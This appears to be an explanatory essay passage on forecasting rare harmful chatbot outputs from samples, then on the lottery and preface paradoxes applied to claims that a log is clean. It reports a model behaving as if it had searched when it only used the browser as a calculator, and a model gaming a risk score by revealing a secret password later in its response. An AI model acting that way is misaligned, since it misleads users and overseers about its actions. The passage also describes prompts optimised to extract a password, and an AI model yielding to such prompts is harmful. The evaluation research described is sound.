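The product is the probability that every response is clean, so this forecast applies directly to the claim that the output never occurred. The chance of at least one hit can be high even if each prompt's risk is low. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a hit, that chance is 63 percent.

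For the main experiments, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line forecasts.

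Forecasts of the aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, made from a sample of 1,000, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. That is impressive for probabilities that ranged from nearly 1 to below 10^−20, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to say "never", because a forecast risk of 1 percent might really be 20 percent.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. That misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. They excluded any substance for which one of 100 prompts already produced the keyword at least half the time. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But a prompt that never produces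 the keyword in a few hundred responses has a measured probability of zero and can't be used to fit the line, so this version of the method still needs some responses that contain the keyword.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the score distribution's extreme end. In most cases, the largest deployment was less than a thousand times the size of the test set, and it was never more than 5,000 times the size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they have not tested it at that scale.

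### When the forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. They split the error for the worst prompt into three main parts:

forecast − truth ≈ noise + curvature − effect of unseen kinds of prompt

The noise usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would exceed the top score among 1,000 prompts, but on the logarithmic scale it uses, the top score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line climbs too fast. This may explain why only 34 percent of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

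The curvature depends on the model. The forecast is again too high if the model's highest scores rise more slowly than a straight line as the number of prompts grows, and too low if they rise faster.

The third part matters most for the claim that something never occurred. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Suppose 1 output in 10 million in the analyst's log answers such a prompt, and each of these outputs has a 50 percent chance of being a hit. A random sample of a million would contain no such output about 90 percent of the time, and would then provide no evidence of the danger. If the whole log contained ten such outputs, the chance that none was a hit would be about 1 in 1,000.

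Schwarzer and Niekum built an example, intended to make the forecasts too low, in which a model had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32 percent of each set on average, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low, but this also happened with prompts that nobody had designed for the purpose. Using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

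Jones and colleagues generated their prompts for each substance with a single set of instructions, so the prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts. If so, the results may understate how often the method would miss a danger in a real log.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of about 60 and 14. They also trained the models to keep their original abilities, and the worst-case risk fell as well in these experiments. However, they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing a password later in its response. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, or at least similar ones.

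### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's simulated deployments avoid one of these problems by using real users' prompts. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements that showed a given misbehaviour as their forecast of its rate after release, then compared that forecast with the measured rate.

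Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that, without these, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

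The simulation could therefore have misled someone about a fairly common behaviour even with a very large sample. At the forecast rate, a sample of 100,000 responses would have about an 18 percent chance of containing no cases, but at the real rate that chance would be close to zero.

To compare forecasts as ratios even when a count was zero, they also added half a case to every count, an adjustment that corresponds to Jeffreys's prior. A simulation of a million responses with no case would then give a rate of one in 2 million rather than zero.

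Their threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour, 0.003 percent, is about 1 in 33,000. Like any other sample, the simulation can miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would miss about 90 percent of the time. In a log the size of the analyst's, such a failure would occur about ten times.

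They suggest that future simulations could use a form of importance sampling, concentrating on the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for that selection. This would not reveal a failure that none of the old conversations could trigger, such as one that arises only when users have access to a new tool.

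## What is the lottery paradox, and how does a log produce one?

Until the analyst has read the whole log, it contains unchecked outputs that are probably clean. For any one of these outputs, it seems reasonable to believe that it is clean. But an analyst who believes this of every unread output, and combines these beliefs, ends up believing that the log contains no hits, even if that is improbable. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the same problem for a lottery in 1961.

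### Three principles that conflict

Three principles about rational belief produce the paradox, as Douven explains in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*:

- The threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis: one may believe whatever is probable enough.
- The conjunction principle: whoever may believe each of several things may believe them all together.
- The ban on contradictions: nobody may believe an explicit contradiction.

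The threshold view appeals to people who want to avoid scepticism. Almost any belief about the world could be mistaken, so if belief required certainty, people could believe almost nothing about it. *The lottery paradox* (2002), a chapter by the philosopher Doris Olin, gives this as the main reason for thinking that some probability below 1 must be enough for belief.

The conjunction principle appeals to anyone who reasons in steps. For example, a detective concludes from the evidence that the window was open, adds that conclusion to the evidence, and works out who could have climbed in. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, ask what use such reasoning would be if we could not freely build on our earlier conclusions. They admit that the principle fails if "acceptable" means only that the evidence does not rule a claim out, because the evidence often rules out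 neither a claim nor its opposite. But someone who says that an output never occurred is claiming more than that the evidence leaves this possible.

Kyburg's argument needs a fair lottery with exactly one winner. Suppose it has a million tickets and the threshold for belief is 0.99.

1. Ticket 1 lost with probability 0.999999, so by the threshold view one may believe that it lost.
2. The same is true of every other ticket.
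3. By the conjunction principle, one may believe that tickets 1 and 2 both lost, then that tickets 1, 2 and 3 all lost, and so on up to all million.
4. One may also believe that some ticket won, because the rules guarantee it.
5. By the conjunction principle again, one may believe that every ticket lost and that one of them won, which is a contradiction.

Even with a higher threshold, a bigger lottery produces the same contradiction. For example, if belief requires a probability above 0.999999, a lottery with 10 million tickets is enough.

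Each ticket added to the conjunction in step 3 lowers its probability. The chance that the first k tickets all lost is 1 − k/1,000,000, which falls to 0.99 after 10,000 tickets and to one half after 500,000. The conjunction principle applies however low this probability falls.

### The paradox of the preface

A lottery is an artificial case, but authors get into a similar position when they admit that their books probably contain mistakes. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes a mathematics textbook in which R. L. Wilder thanks colleagues for their help and adds that the remaining errors are not their fault. An author like Wilder believes each statement in the book but, having found errors in earlier books, also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems sensible, and an author who claimed to have made no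 mistakes would seem rash.

The book might contain no errors. If it makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99.5 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.7 percent, but in a lottery the chance that every ticket lost is exactly zero.

Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the whole set is not. The author must then change some belief to have a rational set, a consequence Makinson called "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". The author has no particular statement to suspect, so it is hard to see which belief to change. More recent philosophers have tended to blame the threshold view. *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* (Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, 2021) reports that the usual lesson drawn from the preface is that this view is untenable if rational people must also believe the conjunction of their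 beliefs.

### The same paradox in a log

Suppose the analyst learns from the developer's own tests that the chatbot produces hits at a rate of 1 in a million. The clean sample is no reason to doubt this, because at that rate a million outputs contain no hits about 37 percent of the time. Each of the 99 million unread outputs is clean with probability 0.999999, the same as the probability that a given lottery ticket lost. But the unread outputs contain 99 hits on average, and the chance that all of them are clean is

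0.999999^99,000,000 ≈ e^(−99) ≈ 10^(−43)

With a threshold of 0.99, the analyst may believe of each unread output that it is clean, and may also believe that at least one of them is a hit. Under the conjunction principle, the analyst may then believe all of these claims together, which is a contradiction.

The threshold view alone would make the analyst stop much earlier. The chance that a group of unread outputs is entirely clean stays above 0.99 for groups of up to about 10,050. In a group of 700,000, a hit is more likely than not. Above about 4.6 million outputs, the chance of at least one hit exceeds 0.99, so the analyst may believe that the group contains one.

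Whether a log produces a contradiction depends on the rate. The table compares the lottery and the book with the unread outputs at three possible rates.

| Claims | Number of claims | Probability of each | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lottery ticket lost | 1 million | 0.999999 | 0 |
| Each statement in the book is true | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.7% |
| Each unread output is clean, rate 1 in 1 million | 99 million | 0.999999 | 10^(−43) |
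| Each unread output is clean, rate 1 in 100 million | 99 million | 0.99999999 | 37% |
| Each unread output is clean, rate 1 in 10 billion | 99 million | 0.9999999999 | 99% |

At 1 in 10 billion, the analyst may believe both that each output is clean and that they all are, without conflict. At 1 in 100 million, there is no contradiction either, since neither "all clean" nor "at least one hit" reaches the threshold. But the conjunction principle would still let the analyst believe outright that the output never occurred, which has a 37 percent chance of being true. The analyst could miss this mistake because a log might really be clean, whereas a lottery is guaranteed to have a winner, which contradicts the conclusion that every ticket loses.

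The clean sample barely distinguishes these three rates, so an analyst with no other evidence about the rate has to rely on a prior.

Lottery tickets and logged outputs also differ in how learning about one affects the probabilities for the rest. Learning that one ticket lost makes every other ticket slightly more likely to have won. Learning that one output is clean makes the others slightly more likely to be clean if the analyst doesn't know the rate, and leaves their probabilities unchanged if the analyst does. This difference is a problem for several proposed solutions to the paradox.

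### Giving up the conjunction principle

Kyburg's answer was to drop the conjunction principle. Richard Foley, who named the Lockean thesis, also accepts that someone may rationally believe many things that cannot all be true. An analyst who follows them may believe that any given unread output is clean, and that any given 10,000 are all clean, but may believe that the whole log is clean only if that claim is itself probable enough. If the rate is 1 in a million, the analyst should believe that the log contains a hit.

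David Christensen has made perhaps the most vivid case for this answer. Talbott (2005), reviewing Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place*, retells the example of Professor X, a historian who has just published a book. X believes that every earlier book in his field, including his own, contained errors, and that new books by two more careful colleagues will turn out to contain some too. If X must believe everything that follows from his beliefs, he must also believe that his new book has no errors.

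Christensen then adds a large cash prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. Under the conjunction principle, X would have to believe that he will win it. He would then have no reason to accept a good deal on a used car, since he would expect to afford the car of his dreams soon. The principle would therefore distort his practical decisions as well as his opinion of his book. An analyst who used the principle to conclude that the log is clean might likewise see no point in paying for a filter.

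The obvious objection is that arguments seem to need the principle. If someone believes that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, but isn't entitled to combine the two beliefs, it is unclear why they should accept that Socrates is mortal. Christensen replies that logic limits degrees of confidence instead. Anyone who understands the argument should be at least as confident that Socrates is mortal as that both premises are true. That minimum is still high with two well-supported premises, but it may be close to zero with 99 million. This seems a good reply, because it explains why short arguments work and why the argument for a clean log doesn't.

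Talbott objects that Christensen's replacement has the same kind of problem, because it requires a perfectly rational person's degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability exactly, and nobody's do. A psychologist who had studied other people's statistical errors but insisted that she made none herself would be as absurd as a historian who expected her book to contain no errors. By Christensen's standard, a perfectly rational person would also be practically certain of the trillionth digit of pi without calculating it or looking it up. Talbott is right that this is a strange standard for human beings, but that isn't a reason to accept the conjunction principle. It suggests that both logic and probability describe ideals that people can only approximate.

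Talbott also mentions a more modest kind of theory, which would require people to make only short and simple deductions. Two short deductions in a row need not count as short. If the conjunction principle were limited in this way, the analyst could combine beliefs about a few outputs but not about 99 million. It would be hard to say where a deduction stops being short.

According to Douven, most philosophers now think that giving up the principle altogether would be too great a loss, and some have tried to weaken it instead. One proposal lets people combine their beliefs unless the result is a contradiction. Douven and Williamson prove that this is hardly better. A ticket holder could believe that all the tickets except number 1,000,000 lost, which is consistent, and conclude that number 1,000,000 won, which has a probability of one in a million. The proposal doesn't change the log case,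 because "Every unread output is clean" is consistent and the analyst could still believe it at a probability of 10^(−43).

Gerhard Schurz proved that no minimally adequate account of belief can keep both the threshold view and the conjunction principle while allowing that beliefs may be wrong. According to Douven, Schurz suggests probabilistic limits on the conjunction principle for practical purposes, and for theoretical purposes relies on the idea of believing that something is approximately true. The second idea would presumably let the analyst believe that the log is approximately clean. That belief would be true even if 99 of 100 million outputs were hits, so it is a claim about the rate of hits rather than a flat claim that there were none.

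### Believing one output at a time

Gilbert Harman proposed a way to keep both the threshold view and the conjunction principle. Once people accept something, they may treat it as given and recalculate their other probabilities. Suppose a ticket holder accepts that ticket 1 lost. The winner must then be among the other 999,999 tickets, so each of those is slightly more likely to have won. As the holder accepts that more tickets lost, the probability that the next one lost falls. It reaches 0.99 when 100 tickets remain, and the holder has to stop. The holder avoids a contradiction, but which 100 tickets remain depends only on the order in which the holder considered them.

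With the log, nothing like this stops an analyst who knows the rate. After accepting that one output is clean, the analyst recalculates and finds that the probability that the next is clean is still 0.999999. The same is true after a million steps, or 98 million, so the analyst can go on to accept that the whole log is clean.

The result changes if the analyst first accepts that the log contains a hit, which is almost certain at this rate. Each output the analyst then accepts as clean leaves fewer that could contain the hit, and the analyst has to stop when about 100 are left. The analyst then believes that those 100 outputs contain a hit and that the other 98,999,900 unread outputs are clean, solely because of the order in which the analyst considered them.

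Douven, in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox*, shows more generally that combining Harman's principle with the threshold view creates another paradox.

### Making an exception for lottery propositions

Other philosophers keep the conjunction principle and add an exception to the threshold view. They say high probability is enough for belief unless the proposition is too much like "this ticket lost". The exception must cover lottery propositions but not ordinary beliefs. Douven and Williamson examine three attempts to define it using only logic and probability.

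- John Pollock excludes a proposition if it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that cannot all be true, though they could be if any one were removed.
- Sharon Ryan excludes it if it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that are not highly probable taken together.
- Igor Douven, in earlier work, excludes it if it belongs to a set whose members are each highly probable, but not once one assumes that all the others are true.

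Each rule excludes the belief that a particular ticket lost. If the rate is 1 in a million, each rule also excludes the belief that a particular unread output is clean, because that belief belongs to a set with the same belief about each of the other 98,999,999 unread outputs and the claim that the log contains a hit.

Unfortunately, the rules also exclude almost every other belief. Suppose the analyst has visited the company's server room and is therefore 99.9 percent sure that it is on the ground floor. Now take a lottery with a million tickets and, for each ticket, form the sentence "Either the server room is not on the ground floor, or this ticket lost." Each sentence is at least as probable as its second half, so its probability is at least 0.999999. But if the server room is on the ground floor and all million sentences are true, every ticket lost, which is impossible. The belief about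 the server room therefore belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that cannot all be true, and all three rules exclude it. The same argument works for any belief with a probability below 1, so the rules allow one to believe only what is certain.

Restricting the rules to sets whose members make one another less probable, as "ticket 1 lost" and "ticket 2 lost" do, would block the trick with the server room but would not prevent every contradiction. Douven and Williamson describe a case with many highly probable propositions that are independent of one another. With enough of them, it is highly probable that at least one is false. Because none makes any other less probable, the restricted rules permit belief in all of them, and the conjunction principle again produces a contradiction. The unread outputs in a log with a known rate are such a case, so a rule designed for lotteries could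 fail for logs.

### Why no purely formal exception works

Douven and Williamson then prove that further repairs of this kind cannot succeed when there are finitely many equally probable possibilities. They call a property of propositions "structural" if it depends only on features that stay the same when those possibilities are reshuffled, such as how probable a proposition is and how it relates logically to others. They prove that one may rationally believe a contradiction if three conditions hold: a structural property is enough to make a proposition rational to believe, at least one proposition with a probability below 1 has that property, and the conjunction principle is true.

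A fair twenty-sided die shows how the proof works. Suppose a rule permits the belief that the roll was neither 19 nor 20, which has a probability of 90 percent. If the rule uses only logic and probability, it cannot treat one face differently from another. Swapping face 20 with face 1 turns the belief into "the roll was neither 19 nor 1", so the rule must permit that too. Repeating the swap with each of the other faces produces a set of permitted beliefs that together rule out every face. By the conjunction principle, one may then believe that the die landed on no face.

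An unread output is not equally likely to be clean or a hit, but we can model each output as a draw from a drum of a million balls, one of them marked "hit". Every sequence of 99 million draws is then equally probable, so the theorem applies. If a formal rule permits the belief that one unread output is clean, and the conjunction principle holds, the rule also permits a contradiction.

Douven and Williamson also prove a version of the theorem that applies when belief depends on how a probability was reached. If learning means becoming certain of something and adjusting the other probabilities to match, a formal rule that takes this history into account will still permit belief in something with a probability of zero. The history might seem relevant because the analyst has learned something by reading a million outputs, whereas a ticket holder knows only the rules of the lottery, and perhaps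 a high probability is enough for belief when it results from the right kind of evidence.

The proof does not cover evidence that leaves observers unsure what they have observed, such as a glimpse of a coloured cloth by candlelight. An analyst with an unreliable search tool is in a similar position. Douven and Williamson acknowledge this gap but doubt that the usual theory of such evidence offers a way to avoid the proof's conclusion, because Williamson has argued elsewhere that the theory matters little to the study of knowledge.

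Another objection is that the theorem assumes all the possibilities are equally probable. Every uncertain proposition then looks like a lottery proposition, so perhaps a good rule should reject them all in that setting and still permit beliefs about server rooms elsewhere. Douven and Williamson reply that a solution should at least work in the simplest cases. They also extend the result approximately to cases with infinitely many possibilities. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, argues that a very similar argument works under much weaker assumptions. The restriction to finite cases matters little for a log, since the number of outputs is finite.

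The theorem allows rules that use more than logic and probability, such as Dana Nelkin's. In a chapter of Douven's collection, she holds that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. She contrasts the belief that a lottery ticket will lose with her belief that she will be in Munich next month. The Munich belief is less probable, since a cancelled flight or a volcanic eruption could keep her away, but her plans and flight receipt also support it. On this view, an analyst who knows only the rate may believe that an unread output is very probably clean, but not that it is clean. The analyst therefore cannot use the conjunction principle to conclude that all the unread outputs are clean.

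Nelkin's solution keeps the other two principles, but it allows people to believe the less probable of two claims without believing the more probable one. Nelkin acknowledges that many philosophers who deny that the holder knows the ticket lost still say that believing it lost must surely be rational, given the odds.

### Stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory also keeps the conjunction principle, along with a form of the threshold view in which the threshold can vary. Under this theory, a rational belief must have a high probability that would stay high if the believer learned anything they regard as possible. In the simplest version, "high" means above one half.

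Suppose a ticket holder is interested only in whether ticket 1 lost. The two possibilities are that it lost and that it won, and the belief that it lost is stable because no information compatible with it would make it improbable. Now suppose the holder is interested in which ticket won. The holder might then learn that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is compatible with ticket 1 having lost but would lower the probability that it lost to one half. The belief is no longer stable, so the holder should not believe that ticket 1 lost.

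The same happens with the log, with hits occurring at a rate of 1 in a million. An analyst who asks only whether output 7 is clean may believe that it is, and one who asks only whether the unread outputs include a hit may believe that they do. An analyst who asks both questions may believe both answers, since the hit could easily be in another unread output.

But an analyst who asks whether each unread output is a hit may believe almost nothing. Learning that exactly one of outputs 7 and 8 is a hit would reduce the probability that output 7 is clean to one half, so the belief that it is clean is not stable. The strongest stable belief is that at least one unread output is clean. Its probability is about 1 − 10^(−594,000,000), and every other belief must be at least that probable.

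Douven writes that the theory's main drawback is that it makes rational belief sensitive to context. Two analysts with the same log, sample and probabilities may differ over output 7 because one is thinking about the rest of the log in more detail. This is awkward for a report, whose readers may have a different question in mind, though it might be tolerable for private beliefs. Leitgeb has looked for ways to make the theory less dependent on context.

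Hans Rott has objected that Leitgeb's theory is too sceptical. He calculated the chance that a random set of probabilities would lead to informative beliefs under several theories, as Douven and Rott describe. An otherwise similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly did much better than Leitgeb's. Lin and Kelly compare possibilities with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. In its simplest form, their rule lets people dismiss any possibility that is far less probable than the most probable one.

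The rule gives a sensible answer for the lottery. All the tickets are equally likely to have won, so the holder cannot dismiss any of them and may not believe that ticket 1 lost. But the rule can give a startling answer for the log. If the analyst asks which unread outputs are hits, every possible answer is extremely improbable, but "none of them" is the most probable. Any answer that names one particular output as the only hit is about a million times less probable, and answers that name more hits are less probable still. Unless the rule requires odds longer than a million to one, the analyst may dismiss all the answers that name hits and believe that the log is clean, although the chance of that is 10^(−43).

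If the analyst asks how many hits there are, the same rule gives the opposite result. The most probable numbers are 98 and 99, each with a chance of about 4 percent, and zero is so much less probable that the analyst may dismiss it.

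## Can statistics alone give knowledge that a ticket lost?

Kyburg's paradox comes from combining many beliefs, but a related puzzle about knowledge arises with a single ticket. Most philosophers think that a ticket holder whose only evidence is the odds cannot know that the ticket lost, even if it did, though they disagree about why. A few think that the holder does know.

The analyst is in a similar position with any single unread output. Suppose output 7 is clean, and the analyst, who hasn't read it, believes it is clean because hits are so rare. If the belief that a lottery ticket lost falls short of knowledge, the analyst's belief may too.

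### The newspaper and the safari

Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1968 that people can learn things from newspapers even though newspapers make mistakes. *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (DeRose 1996) gives the example of someone who reads that the Chicago Bulls beat the New York Knicks. The newspaper has sometimes printed scores the wrong way round, so this reader is more likely to be wrong than someone who believes that a particular ticket out of 20 million lost. Yet the reader seems to know that the Bulls won, while the other person doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost.

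The comparison is trickier when the newspaper reports the lottery itself. Baumann (2004), in *Lotteries and Contexts*, imagines a lottery with odds of 1 in a million and a newspaper that gets 1 lottery result in 1,000 wrong, and says that the chance of error is a thousand times greater for someone who relies on the paper than for someone who relies on the odds. But even when the paper is wrong, the holder's ticket has usually still lost. If every ticket is equally likely to be the real winner in those cases, reading that another number won lowers the holder's chance of having won from 1 in a million to about 1 in a billion.

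Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, avoids this difficulty by using two lotteries. Bob has a ticket in a community lottery with 100 tickets and another in a national lottery with a million. He has heard on television that another number won the community lottery, but he hasn't heard the national result. If the announcer misreads the winning number slightly more than 1 time in 10,000, Bob's chance of having won the community lottery is just over 1 in a million, which is higher than his chance of having won the national one. Even so, he seems to know that he lost the community lottery but not that he lost the national one.

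Jonathan Vogel and John Hawthorne showed that the problem extends to many everyday claims to knowledge. Someone with a modest salary seems to know that they won't be able to afford a safari next year. But they could afford one if they won the lottery, so what they seem to know implies that they won't win. As Hawthorne puts the puzzle, people don't think they know that a ticket will lose, but they do think they know many ordinary things that imply its holder won't suddenly become rich.

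The inference relies on a principle called single-premise closure. If someone knows one thing and competently deduces another from it, without losing their knowledge of the first, they come to know the second. This principle assumes less than the conjunction principle, because it starts from a single piece of knowledge and so doesn't add up many small risks. Three plausible claims conflict: the person knows that they can't afford a safari, they don't know that they will lose the lottery, and closure is true.

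The same conflict can arise for output 7. Suppose a user asked the chatbot for a cake recipe, and output 7 is the reply. The user's friend, who hasn't seen it, might claim to know that the chatbot sent a cake recipe and nothing else. If so, the friend can deduce that it did not send poison instructions.

A problem with giving up the ordinary knowledge is that doing so in all such cases comes close to general scepticism. Hawthorne's other examples include knowing where one's car is, which implies that nobody has just stolen it.

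### Would the holder have believed it anyway?

In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition, which is that someone knows a thing only if they would not have believed it by the same method had it been false. If the ticket had won, its holder would still have looked at the odds and believed that it lost, so the holder doesn't know. If the Bulls had lost, the paper would probably have reported it, and the reader would not have believed that they won.

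The belief about the safari also passes the test. If the person could afford one, it would probably be because of something like a better job, which they would know about. Nozick's theory therefore allows them to know that they can't afford a safari without knowing that they will lose the lottery, so it is incompatible with closure. DeRose is unwilling to give up closure, so he uses the condition only to explain why people deny that the holder knows, not as part of a definition of knowledge.

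To support this explanation, DeRose imagines a newspaper with a new printing process that prevents most errors but reverses all the scores in one copy out of a million. He thinks readers would still say that they know the Bulls won, but not that they know their own copy is not the faulty one. Sensitivity explains both reactions. If the Bulls had lost, the reader's copy would almost certainly have reported the loss, but a reader with the faulty copy would not have noticed anything wrong.

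Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, offers a counterexample. Kattie buys a ticket from a machine that pays out the prize immediately if the ticket wins. Losers have to wait for an announcement, and none of the players knows about this arrangement. Kattie gets a ticket and no money, and believes from the odds alone that she has lost. If she had won, she would have had the prize and would not have believed that she had lost. Her belief is therefore sensitive in the simplest sense, but she seems to know no more than any other ticket holder.

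Nozick's condition refers to the same method, which handles Kattie's case. We have to imagine that she won and still relied on the odds, perhaps because the machine had jammed, and she would then have been wrong. But Zhao argues that this version rules out too much. Cindy knows that her ticket is one of 100,000 and concludes that she is unlikely to win, and she seems to know that she is unlikely to win. However, if someone had secretly rigged the lottery in her favour, she would have reasoned from the same odds to the same conclusion, so her belief is insensitive.

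A defender could describe Cindy's method more broadly, as using statistics of any kind. If she had bought so many tickets that she was likely to win, she would have learned this from the statistics. Zhao replies that people would then also have knowledge if they concluded that a win was unlikely merely because they had lost a few times before.

Ernest Sosa gives another case where sensitivity seems too strict. Someone who drops a rubbish bag down the chute in a block of flats seems to know that it will soon be in the basement. If it had snagged on the way down, they would still have believed this.

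Under the sensitivity condition, the analyst does not know that output 7 is clean, because the analyst would have believed it was clean even if it had been a hit. But the analyst can know that fewer than 1 output in 100,000 is a hit, because if hits had been more common than that, the sample of a million outputs would almost certainly have included some. Cindy's problem doesn't arise here, because the results of a random sample depend on the true rate, while the advertised odds of a rigged lottery do not. The sensitivity condition therefore allows the analyst to know the rate claim but not the claim about a single output, which is a point in its favour even if it fails as a general theory of knowledge.

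### Could the holder easily have been wrong?

The safety condition, which is unrelated to AI safety, says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Philosophers usually state this in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. The belief must be true in every world that is close to the actual one and where the person forms the belief by the same method. Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of this condition.

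Pritchard applies the safety condition to lotteries by pointing out that a ticket would win if a few coloured balls fell differently, so a world in which it wins is close, however improbable the win. A misprint in a reliable newspaper would require more changes. Mark McEvoy disagrees, since newspapers do print wrong results. Zhao also mentions a reading on which the holder's belief is safe, because winning a lottery isn't easy in the everyday sense. Whether the belief is safe thus depends on a notion of closeness that nobody has made precise.

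Zhao's main counterexample is Jimmy, who believes, based on the odds, that he won't win a 100,000-ticket lottery. Unknown to the players, the company has run out of money and plans to announce that an unsold ticket has won. Jimmy's belief is safe because he could not easily have won: the company would have needed better finances and a change of plan. Yet he seems just as ignorant as a player in an honest lottery.

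Some defenders use a stricter version, global safety, which requires that the same method could not easily have produced a false belief about a similar matter. They can use it to handle an earlier case by Fernando Broncano-Berrocal, in which a dog eats Lottie's ticket and the ticket's number then wins. Lottie correctly believes that she won't win, and she could not easily have been wrong, but the same reasoning would have led her to believe falsely that her number would not come up.

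Jimmy's case is harder to deal with. His method involves one false belief, that he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning, but Zhao argues that he reasons from this belief and his method doesn't produce it. The conclusions he could easily have drawn from it, such as that he is unlikely to win, are true.

A defender of the safety condition might reply that safety is only one requirement for knowledge, and that Jimmy fails another. Zhao answers that Jimmy and an ordinary ticket holder make the same inference from the same kind of evidence, so it would be strange if they were ignorant for different reasons. This weakens the claim that safety explains what is wrong with believing something on the odds alone, though it doesn't refute the safety condition, since a belief can have more than one defect. Kattie would not have believed that she lost if she had won, and Jimmy could not easily have won,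 yet neither seems to know that their ticket lost. Together, the two cases support Zhao's broader conclusion that judgements about lottery beliefs do not follow what happens in any particular set of imagined circumstances.

Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, reaches a similar result with an honest lottery. A federation of planets holds the lottery, and each planet chooses one digit of the winning number by a huge process lasting nearly five thousand years. One planet, for example, waits for fungus to grow into the shape of a digit. No world with a different winner is close, because too much would have to change for another number to win. Yet a ticket holder who knows only the odds still seems not to know that they lost.

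The same weakness appears in the case of the log. Suppose output 7 is a reply to the request for a cake recipe, and output 8 is a reply to a request for poison instructions, which the chatbot happened to refuse. Only output 8 could easily have been a hit, but an analyst who has read neither the prompts nor the outputs has the same evidence about both. Under the simple safety condition, this analyst may know that output 7 is clean without knowing that output 8 is, and cannot tell which is which. Under global safety, the analyst probably knows neither, because the same reasoning could easily have produced a false belief about output 8.

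### Would a win need explaining?

Smith's alternative concerns justification, which he takes to be whatever makes a belief a good candidate for knowledge. In an example he adapts from Dana Nelkin, a computer chooses its background colour at random when it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees a blue screen.

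Bruce could be hallucinating, or a coloured light could be shining on the screen, so he probably has more than a 1 in a million chance of being wrong. The owner, who knows only the odds, is therefore less likely to be wrong about the colour. Yet Bruce seems justified in believing that the screen is blue, while the owner seems justified only in believing that it very probably is. Smith's explanation is that Bruce could be wrong only if something had gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting, whereas the owner could be wrong without anything having gone wrong, since the red value was as normal an outcome as any other.

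Smith says that evidence gives a proposition normic support if the proposition is true in the most normal circumstances in which the evidence holds. If the proposition were false, that would need a special explanation. He proposes that justification requires normic support, however high the probability. A ticket holder lacks normic support for believing the ticket lost, because a win needs no more explanation than a loss. In the community lottery, Bob has normic support for believing he lost, because he could have won only if the announcer had made a mistake.

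Smith also uses Bob to criticise the explanation from sensitivity. Suppose Bob did win the community lottery and the announcer misread his number. Bob would be mistaken in thinking that he had lost, but it would still be reasonable for him to think so, and even to throw the ticket away. Sensitivity can't explain why, because Bob's evidence here is not sensitive to whether he lost. Normic support can, since it doesn't depend on whether the belief is true.

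Denying that statistics can justify a belief about a ticket may lead to scepticism about everyday beliefs. Hawthorne notes that people have only statistical grounds for thinking that an apparently healthy person won't have a fatal heart attack soon. Smith replies that a sudden heart attack in a healthy person would call for an explanation, while a lottery win would not. He concedes that some ordinary beliefs may turn out to rule out things that are merely unlikely, and says that people should then add "probably". This concession seems honest but uncomfortable, because it makes the justification of everyday beliefs depend on how far chance governs hearts, cars and refrigerators, which few people have considered.

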